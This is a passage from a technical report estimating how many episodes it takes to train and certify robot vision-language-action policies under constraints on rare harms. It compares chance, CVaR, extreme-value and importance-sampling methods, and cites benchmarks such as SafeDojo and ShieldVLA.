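- Costs are never negative, episodes are independent, and no critic helps with the estimates.
- Costs are common enough that the edge of the worst fraction α lies above zero, so α is smaller than f.
- The episodes that an estimate uses do not become wildly unequal as violations get rarer.
- The distance between the policy and its limit stays in proportion to the quantity that the algorithm samples. For an indicator, this means that the violation rate stays a fixed share of δ.
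- The terms in the Cantelli constraint that involve the mean cost and the mean squared cost do not nearly cancel.

A critic can reduce the noise in practice, and the IcyLake experiments used one. Without a critic, the relative variance of the gradient estimate is at least (1 − p)/(pN) for an indicator, whatever the policy. This bound doesn't depend on the assumptions about unequal episodes or distance from the limit. If an update needs about ten harmful episodes to find a usable direction, a policy that does harm once in 10,000 episodes needs about 100,000 episodes for each update, and more as it gets safer.

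### When the rare harm is the only cost

In Tangri and Calliess's analysis, the Cantelli bound loses its advantage when the injury is the robot's only cost, because f then equals p. There are also no other costly episodes from which to estimate CVaR. For Policy B, the indicator, CVaR, the Cantelli bound and the plain average would all depend on the 1 episode in 1,000 that ends in an injury. An average-cost budget on injuries alone therefore needs about as many episodes as a chance constraint on them.

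Common minor costs help less than the formula suggests. If a robot causes Policy A's knocks in 10% of episodes and Policy B's injuries in another 0.1%, its average cost is 0.2 and f is about 10%, so 1/(fN) is about 10/N. But the true relative variance of the average is about 250/N. A few injuries contribute half of the total cost, so the costs of the episodes are too unequal for the formula's assumption to hold.

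If injuries were a thousand times rarer, the average would be easy to measure, but nearly all of it would come from knocks, so a precise average would give almost no information about injuries.

Estimating an average cost takes few trials when costly events are frequent, as they usually are in VLA benchmarks. In the kitchen tests by Fan and colleagues, 38% to 56% of the successful episodes contained a violation. Even at a rate of 20%, 400 episodes are enough for a relative standard error of 10%. Such benchmarks can compare policies quickly, but they mostly measure frequent, minor problems.

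### The theory of learning under a chance constraint

Lu and Yi studied how many samples an algorithm needs to learn a good policy under a chance constraint. Their main result is for tabular problems, which have few enough states and actions to list. The algorithm can also try any action in any state any number of times, as in a simulator that can start in any state.

Their algorithm samples every state–action pair n times and records where each action led. It then calculates the probability of a violation step by step, using the remaining budget described earlier. At each step it uses the worst next-state probabilities consistent with the data. The resulting upper limit holds for all policies at once, including one chosen after looking at the data, so the algorithm doesn't need new episodes for each candidate.

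The number of samples that suffices is, apart from constants and logarithms,

$$|S|\,|A|\,\Bigl(\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H}{\rho^2}\Bigr), \qquad H = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the permitted loss of reward. H is roughly how many steps ahead still matter under the discount factor γ, so a factor of 0.99 gives 100 steps. The safety margin ρ is how far the comparison policy's violation probability stays below the limit δ. The term with ε has the same form as in problems with no constraint, and in problems with an average-cost budget that the policy may overshoot slightly, so in this sense a chance constraint need not increase the number of trials. The term with ρ covers the trials needed to be certain that the limit holds. Theorems about average-cost budgets that must hold exactly also need a margin, but its definition is different,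 so Lu and Yi call the two safety terms "not directly comparable".

In the battery problem, the algorithm found the best policy in all 60 trials with 5,000 samples for each state–action pair. A method that used a strict average-cost budget to guarantee the same limit returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. However, the limit in this problem was 15%.

For rare harm, the term with ρ dominates. A probability can't be negative, so ρ can't exceed δ. If δ is 1 in 10,000, 1/ρ² is at least 100 million, and the formula multiplies that by the number of state–action pairs and by H.

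Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound of the same form, which would mean that no algorithm can do much better. But the bound covers the worst case, and the example behind its safety term has a violation limit of about 0.22 or more, so it doesn't show that a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 1/ρ² samples. An event with a probability near 0.22 varies much more from episode to episode than a very rare one. Repeating the argument with a small limit δ would give roughly δ/ρ² instead of 1/ρ². If the margin ρ is half the limit, δ/ρ² equals 4/δ. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that is 40,000 samples, which is close to what the rule of three gives.

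The gap is just as large for their second algorithm, which learns from whole episodes and then tests the finished policy on fresh ones. To be 95% sure about one constraint, it uses about 7.4/ρ² test episodes, or 740 million when ρ is 1 in 10,000, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. The algorithm needs more because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for an event as variable as a coin toss. A developer could replace the inequality with an exact binomial bound based on the number of harms.

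Under this theory, certifying safety still requires looking at enough cases. In a problem with 1,000 state–action pairs, if each action has at most two possible outcomes, 5,000 harmless samples of an action can't rule out a probability of about 0.4% that its next use causes harm. The main result also assumes a planner that can find the best policy meeting the limit, and Lu and Yi prove that finding it exactly is NP-hard. A robot with cameras has far too many states to list, so the formula doesn't apply to a VLA.

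### Extrapolating from moderately bad episodes

Extreme value theory estimates the frequency of very bad outcomes from outcomes that are only fairly bad. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This gives a formula for the probability of a cost above some larger value x:

$$P(C > x) \approx P(C > u)\left(1 + \frac{\xi\,(x-u)}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

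The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail decays. When ξ is 0, the tail decays exponentially. When ξ is positive, very large costs are more likely, and when it is negative, costs have a maximum.

Suppose the cost is the strongest contact force in an episode, and it exceeds 50 newtons in 500 of 10,000 episodes. If the fit gives σ = 10 and ξ = 0.1, the estimated probability of a force above 150 newtons is 0.05 × 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 20,000. The developer would probably not have seen such an episode.

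But the estimate is sensitive to ξ. With the same σ, ξ = 0 gives about 1 in 440,000 and ξ = 0.2 gives about 1 in 5,000. With 500 episodes above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.05, so both values are only two standard errors from the fitted one.

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, used this idea to train policies on the CVaR of the worst episodes. With the fitted tail, CVaR has a formula of its own, in which s is the share of episodes above u divided by α:

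$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right)$$

In the contact-force example, the worst 0.1% of episodes would average about 114 newtons.

The main test used 2,000 episodes per update and the worst 0.2%, so a plain average used only four observations. Fitting the tail led to a good policy faster than plain averaging, and its advantage was largest when the tail was heaviest. But the test drew its costs from an exact generalized Pareto distribution, the ideal case for this method. A second test, on hedging a financial option, used more realistic costs and the worst 0.1%. The method again beat plain averaging, by more with 1,000 episodes per update than with 10,000, though neither method settled on the best policy.

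The policies in both tests each had one adjustable parameter. The method measures the effect of each parameter by changing it slightly and rerunning the batch, so a VLA with 7 billion parameters would need 7 billion extra batches per update. Davar and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for small policies.

The method called EVO, by Gao and colleagues, uses the same theory with neural networks. It takes the policy's average cost as the threshold and requires the average plus a margin from the fitted tail to stay within the budget:

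$$J_C(\pi) + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\nu n}{N_u}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right] \le d$$

Here n is the number of samples, N_u is the number that exceed the average, and ν sets how far into the tail the constraint applies. In effect, EVO tightens an average-cost budget by an amount that depends on how bad the worse samples are. It also replays the most extreme samples more often during training. It met its budget on PointCircle1 with 10 samples in the fit, and consistently on PointGoal1 with more than 20. These results, like its others, are for average cost.

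Such small samples can't support much extrapolation, because with 20 excesses the standard error of ξ is about 0.25. Gao and colleagues prove that their estimate of a high quantile has lower variance than the usual one, but they compare the two at equal numbers of samples and count only the samples above the threshold for theirs. For the 99% quantile, with the threshold at the 90% quantile, the theorem gives a variance 11 times lower. With equal numbers of episodes, the same formulas give a variance only about 9% lower.

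EVO makes up for the shortage of samples by reusing those from earlier versions of the policy. It multiplies each old cost by the new policy's probability of taking the same action, divided by the old policy's probability. This keeps the average correct but changes the shape of the distribution, which the fit is supposed to capture.

Choosing the threshold is difficult in any version. Ordinary episodes distort the fit if it is too low, and too few episodes remain if it is too high. Gao and colleagues warn that the fit may be poor when extreme costs are only slightly higher than normal ones. An average-cost threshold makes a poor fit more likely, because the theory applies to thresholds far out in the tail.

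Extrapolation misleads most when severe harm has a different cause from mild harm. Policy B has no moderately bad episodes to extrapolate from. Adding Policy A's knocks would supply data, but a robot's light bumps against furniture can't be used to estimate how often it will turn round with a knife in its gripper. The method suits harms measured on one scale, such as contact force or stopping distance, where the same process produces both near misses and accidents.

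### Sampling dangerous cases more often

A simulator can also produce more of the rare cases directly. Engineers call this rare-event simulation, and its main tool is importance sampling. The simulator draws dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, and each harm then counts for less:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{harm in episode } i\}, \qquad W_i = \frac{P(s_i)}{Q(s_i)}$$

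P(s) is the real probability of situation s, and Q(s) is its probability in the simulator.

The earlier robot has a person nearby in 1% of its tasks and injures them in 10% of those, so its injury rate is 0.1%. Ordinary testing needs 99,900 episodes to measure that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. If the simulator places a person nearby in half of the episodes, 5% of episodes end in an injury, and each injury is weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is still 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% on average, but reaching the same precision takes 1,900 episodes. The same weights work for training. A batch of 500 episodes would contain about 25 injuries to learn from, compared with about one every two batches under ordinary sampling.

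*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* evaluates its robots this way. It mixes in a small share of ordinary sampling so that no situation becomes impossible to draw. Without that share, the estimate would leave out any situation the simulator never drew, however dangerous.

The danger may also come from the policy's own random choices. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They adjusted a copy of the model until it produced the rare event often, then reweighted the results. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. In the settings where they could best verify the answers, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, after allowing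 for its extra computation. Many VLAs choose actions with a language model, so the technique might carry over. But the experiments involved no robots, and the method doesn't cover chance events in the world, such as a child running into the room.

Importance sampling can give a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose a robot has two unrelated ways of injuring people, each with a probability of 5 in 10,000. A sampler that concentrates on one may make the other appear 100 times less often. In 10,000 episodes, the second kind of injury then has a 95% chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, the estimate is about half the true rate, and its small standard error gives no sign of the problem. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes how this can happen when a program learns where to sample. In a problem with two variables, its method and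 an established one both came within about 2% of the true failure probability. A robot's surroundings involve far more variables, and with many variables a learned sampler can concentrate on a small part of the region where failures occur and miss the rest.

Long episodes are also a problem. If the simulator changes the odds at every step, an episode's weight is the product of the weights at all its steps. Weights that vary by 10% at each of 500 steps give the episode a weight with a relative variance of about 144. Changing only the starting situation avoids this.

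A search that finds 50 ways for a robot to hit someone helps the developer fix the robot, but it doesn't measure how often the robot would hit someone. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that programs that search for individual failures usually cover a limited part of the failure space. The paper offers an importance-sampling estimator whose error has a known limit, at a stated confidence, after a finite number of samples.

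All of these figures describe the simulator. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its simulated tests of pick-and-place robots near the boundary between success and failure. It cites earlier evidence that simulations tend to identify correctly which conditions cause failure, even when the exact thresholds differ on a real robot. A simulated injury rate of 1 in a million could therefore be far from the real rate, although the conditions that caused the simulated injuries may also be dangerous with a real robot.

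Developers can apply the same idea to physical trials by placing a crash-test dummy near the robot in every episode. If the robot completes 3,000 such episodes without hitting the dummy hard, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on its injury rate near people. If a person is nearby in 1% of real tasks, the upper bound on the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. Reaching that bound takes 250 hours of testing, compared with 25,000 hours of ordinary trials. The calculation assumes that the 1% figure is accurate, which developers can check safely by observing homes or workplaces, and that the dummy moves as people do.

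## What does each constraint cost to train on a large vision-language-action policy?

Suppose a developer collects a batch of 256 episodes before each training update, and the policy injures someone in 1 episode in 1,000, as Policy B does. About 77% of the batches will then contain no injuries. A CVaR constraint on the worst 0.1% of episodes will have less than one episode per batch to average, since 0.1% of 256 is about 0.26.

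Collecting more episodes for a VLA takes a lot of compute, because the simulator has to render camera images and a model with up to billions of parameters has to process them each time it chooses actions.

### How much experience do published training runs collect?

Zhang and colleagues trained their household robot on eight H100 GPUs, which ran 32 simulators in parallel. Each update used 128 steps from every simulator, or 4,096 in total. According to *ShieldVLA*, an episode in that benchmark lasts up to 600 steps, so each update equals about seven full-length episodes. Training took 15 million steps for finding or picking up objects and 25 million for doing both. The network they trained is small for a VLA, with six transformer layers on top of pretrained image and text encoders.

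*SafeDojo* trained a 7-billion-parameter version of OpenVLA on 32 A800 GPUs for only 20 to 100 updates. A 14-billion-parameter video model replaced the simulator, and fine-tuning it took another eight GPUs. Each training batch held 8,192 samples. If a sample is one chunk of eight actions, an update covers about 270 episodes of 240 steps.

Policies that don't use cameras can train on far more episodes. Mestres and colleagues ran 4,096 simulators in parallel to train their squatting humanoid for 590 million steps, or 1.2 million episodes.

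The table shows the expected number of injuries in each training run if an injury happens once in 1,000 episodes. It assumes that every episode runs to full length. Successful episodes often end early, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher.

| Training run | Episodes per update | Chance of an injury in one update | Episodes in the whole run | Injuries in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
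| Household robot, finding objects | 7 | 0.7% | 25,000 | 25 |
| SafeDojo, 100 updates | 270 | 24% | 27,000 | 27 |
| Squatting humanoid | 200 | 18% | 1.2 million | 1,200 |

### What would each constraint need?

SafeVLA, SafeDojo and ShieldVLA all set their budget on an average over episodes, so the cost of training a VLA under a chance or CVaR constraint has to be estimated from the size of their runs.

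Like the earlier estimate, the next table assumes an update needs about ten harmful episodes, or ten episodes in the worst group. It uses the household robot's 600-step episodes and 15 million steps.

| Constraint | Episodes per update | Updates in 15 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average-cost budget on all violations, as trained | 7 | 3,700 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 100 | 250 |
| CVaR of the worst 0.1% | 10,000 | 2.5 |
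| Chance constraint or average-cost budget on an injury with a rate of 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| The same, with a rate of 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.25 |

The average-cost budget needs few episodes here because the robot initially commits about a dozen violations per episode. For an injury that occurs once in 1,000 episodes, one update needs 10,000 episodes, which would take about 35 days on a physical robot at five minutes per episode. The table has no row for a worst-case constraint because trials alone cannot show that a policy satisfies it.

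Chance and CVaR constraints on total cost also require the policy to keep track of the harm it has already done. The household policy sees only its last 100 steps, so by step 400 it has no record of a collision at step 50. A developer would have to add the running cost as an input to the pretrained network. A simulator can supply that number, but in a home the robot would have to measure its own harm. If it failed to notice that it had broken a vase, it would act as if the breakage had used none of its budget.

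### Do larger policies need more trials?

One theorem seems to suggest that they do. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm keeps the policy close to its safety limit if each update uses enough independent episodes. The required number N depends on the number of parameters m:

$$N \ge \max\left\{\frac{2B^2\ln(4/\kappa)}{\varepsilon^2},\; \frac{2\,m\,G^2\ln(4m/\kappa)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

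Here ε is the permitted sampling error, and κ is the probability that the error in an update's estimates exceeds ε. B is the largest value one episode can contribute to the constraint estimate, and G is the largest value it can contribute to any one component of the gradient.

With B = G = 1, ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, the left-hand term, for the constraint's value, is about 880 episodes for a policy of any size. The right-hand term, for the gradient, is about 4 × 10¹³ episodes for a policy with 7 billion parameters. The fleet that runs a million episodes a day would need about 100,000 years to collect enough for one update.

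The factor m appears because the bound treats each component of the gradient separately. To keep the length of the error vector below ε, each of the m components must be accurate to within ε/√m, which takes m times as many episodes. The logarithm accounts for the chance that at least one component misses its target.

This condition guarantees that N episodes are enough in the worst case, but fewer may also be enough. The worst case is extreme because if all 7 billion components could reach 1, the gradient could have a length of more than 80,000, and the condition still limits the error to 0.1. If the whole gradient from one episode instead has a length of at most 1, the average squared error is at most 1/N for any number of parameters, so 100 episodes bring the typical error down to 0.1.

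Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments did not meet the condition. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, so the formula requires over 500 million episodes per update. They used about 200, and the robot still learned to stay within its height limit.

A larger policy may still be harder to train, because the length of the gradient may grow with the policy. The published runs don't settle this. SafeDojo's 7-billion-parameter policy improved within 100 updates, while the much smaller humanoid network took about 6,000, but SafeDojo's policy had already learned from robot demonstrations and the two did different tasks. A developer can also train fewer parameters. For its simulated arm, *ShieldVLA* trained low-rank adapters, small additions to a frozen network, in the language layers.

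Rarer harms require more samples, whatever the size of the policy. An error of 0.1 is useless for a harm with a probability of 0.001. Measuring that probability to within a tenth of its value means reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.0001, which multiplies both terms of the formula by a million. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the formula overstates how many samples a rare event needs, but the number does rise as the harm becomes rarer.

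### Scenes built to provoke accidents

Developers can make harm more common in training by choosing dangerous scenes. Zhang and colleagues drew on 150,000 generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 three-dimensional objects to provoke the five kinds of unsafe behaviour they penalised. The version of their policy trained in plain single rooms was less safe and succeeded less often (64.5% against 86.5%).

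An average over such scenes no longer matches the average in real use. Suppose a person is nearby in 1% of real tasks but in half of the training episodes. A limit of 1 injury in 1,000 training episodes then allows at most 1 in 500 episodes with a person present, or 1 in 50,000 real tasks, which is fifty times as strict as the stated limit. The limit is looser for a harm that happens only when nobody is around, such as breaking a flask in an empty laboratory. Those situations make up half of training but 99% of real tasks, so the real rate can be almost twice the limit.

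Reweighting the episodes would restore the original meaning if the developer knew how often each situation occurs in use. The three VLA methods instead set their budgets on the training mix.

Some evidence suggests that caution learned this way carries over to other places. Zhang and colleagues tested their policy, without further training, on a dataset with 81 types of scene. Its average cost was 1.0 and its success rate was 39%, compared with 10.5 and 37% for FLaRe.

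The evidence about harms left out of the training cost is weaker. The researchers asked GPT-4 to identify further kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as knocking objects over or misusing electrical appliances. The constrained policy's total cost for five of these was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. But the original five tests already caught 95–100% of the same events, so the new categories mostly covered harm that training had already penalised.

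### Near misses and contact force

A designer can also assign a cost to events that come before harm. For example, Mestres and colleagues assigned a cost to their drone entering a 0.1 m zone around each obstacle. The drone has to enter that zone before it hits the obstacle, so a limit on entering also limits collisions. Their smoothed cost also used a prediction of the drone's path over the next half second.

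However, the constraint now controls closeness, and the rate of serious harm depends on what happens inside the zone. If 5% of episodes enter the zone and 1 entry in 100 ends in a hard collision, the collision rate is 1 in 2,000 episodes. A policy could lower the cost by entering half as often, yet make collisions more violent by moving faster when it does enter.

Contact force measures severity better than distance or speed does, but it gives little warning. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan and colleagues checked 24 VLA policies against limits on contact force, tilt and displaced objects. In tabletop episodes that broke a force limit, the longest stretch above it typically lasted one control step. In kitchen episodes it typically lasted four steps, or at most 200 milliseconds. The force also showed little gradual rise beforehand. Tilts and displaced objects, by contrast, typically stayed over the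 limit for dozens of steps. A cost on distance or speed is therefore more likely than a cost on force to warn the algorithm before a blow.

Across 18,000 episodes, 58% of the failures and 22% of the successes (3,324 episodes) were unsafe, meaning they broke at least one limit. Among five policies that Fan and colleagues tested on the same kitchen episodes, the success rate ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe episodes stayed between 49% and 52%. Of all nine policies tested in the kitchens, the one with the highest success rate ranked sixth for safety. Outside simulation, 4 of 26 successful episodes in a small trial with a physical arm were unsafe.

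Some of this harm may come from the task itself. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every policy broke a limit every time it succeeded. In 15 of 58 tasks, even the safest policy was unsafe in at least a fifth of its successes. Fan and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the violations are unavoidable. But if a task can't be done safely, no policy can both do it and meet a constraint on those violations. The Lagrange multiplier then keeps rising until the policy stops doing the task, unless the designer relaxes the constraint.

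Training takes little data when violations are frequent. Fan and colleagues recorded 1,600 episodes from the policy π0.5, built 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe success from the same starting position, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. This method sets no limit on harm, so it doesn't guarantee any final rate. It also needs unsafe successes to compare with safe ones, and at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the 1,600 episodes would have contained only about two harmful ones.

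Scoring every image for danger also takes computing time. *ShieldVLA* used a vision-language model to score 25,600 small images in about 26 minutes on eight GPUs. At that speed, scoring all 15 million steps of the household robot's training would take about 11 days. The benefit was also uneven. When the household robot had to find and fetch an object, a signal that marked only collisions led to more safe successes than the detailed scores (60% against 49%), although its average cost was higher (7.1 against 5.5).

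### Critics that learn from many episodes

A cost critic lets one accident influence the policy in other episodes. If the robot hits a chair after turning too late, the critic learns to predict a high cost for similar images and actions. That prediction then penalizes the policy the next time the robot approaches a chair in a similar way, even if it doesn't hit it.

The critic can be smaller than the policy. For the household robot and the arm, ShieldVLA reused the VLA's image encoder unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it.

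The constraint then depends on how well the critic generalises. A critic trained on collisions with furniture may or may not give a sensible warning near a person, and there is no way to check without data on people. The way training uses the critic also matters. In ShieldVLA's tests on the wheeled robot, using the same critic as a Lagrangian penalty instead of a switch between reward and recovery reduced safe successes from 54% to 33% and raised the average cost from 6.9 to 7.8.

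### Imagined episodes

*SafeDojo* avoids real accidents during policy training by predicting them. Its video model generates the next eight frames from the current scene and a proposed chunk of actions, then continues from its own output. A small network estimates from each frame whether the task has succeeded. Another, the safety head, estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. The episode cost is the average of the 16 highest probabilities, which must average at most 0.2 over episodes.

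Averaging the worst 16 steps resembles CVaR, but the average is taken over the tail within an episode, not across episodes as in a CVaR constraint. The budget would allow a collision with probability 1 lasting 16 steps or more in one episode out of five. A blow lasting one step adds only 1/16, or about 0.06, so the budget would allow one in every episode.

SafeDojo has no critic. It generates groups of 16 episodes from the same starting point and compares each episode's cost cᵢ with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

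$$A_i = \frac{c_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every action in the episode receives the same score, which training multiplies by the Lagrange multiplier and subtracts from a matching score for reward. If one episode in a group of 16 has a cost and the other 15 have none, its score is about 3.9 whether the cost is 1 or 100, so the comparison no longer reflects severity. Only the multiplier would still change with the size of the cost.

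The multiplier has little time to adjust, though, because there are at most about 100 updates and each changes it by only 0.05 times the gap between the average cost and the budget. Its starting value therefore matters a great deal. On one task, the safe success rate was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. With a chance constraint of 1 in 1,000 and the same step size, 100 updates without harm would lower the multiplier by only 0.005, so the constraint would act almost like a fixed penalty. With a larger step size, a single injury would cause a larger jump.

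The main test used 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle close to the object the robot had to handle. The collision rates below are averages over the tasks.

| Method | Success | Success without a collision | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| VLSA's run-time filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% |

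SafeDojo completed more tasks safely than SafeVLA mainly because it completed more tasks overall, and its collision rate was only 1.5 percentage points lower. SafeVLA also received only as many updates as SafeDojo in this comparison, far fewer than in the original SafeVLA work. When the researchers moved the obstacles into the robot's path, each method completed about 49.5% of tasks safely.

On one task, the average predicted cost was 0.101, well within the budget, but 28% of the test episodes contained a collision. According to the SafeDojo paper, meeting the predicted budget does not establish that the policy meets the original constraint when deployed. On a physical arm, SafeDojo completed 38 of 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the obstacle, while SafeVLA completed 20, 18 of them without touching it.

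False alarms are a bigger problem when the harm is rare. Suppose a safety head catches every harmful episode and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. With a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, about ten of every eleven flagged episodes are harmless, and training would mostly teach the policy to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms.

The head also needs examples of the harm. For each set of four tasks, SafeDojo used 1,500 simulated episodes, half of them with collisions. Trial and error caused far more accidents: one SafeVLA policy in the same comparison went through 4,282 unsafe episodes in training. Collisions with a nearby box are easy to collect, but at Policy B's rate, gathering 750 injuries would take 750,000 episodes, thirty times as many as in the household robot's whole training run. Developers could instead stage accidents with simulated people, but the head would then learn to recognise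 the kinds of accident they had thought to stage.
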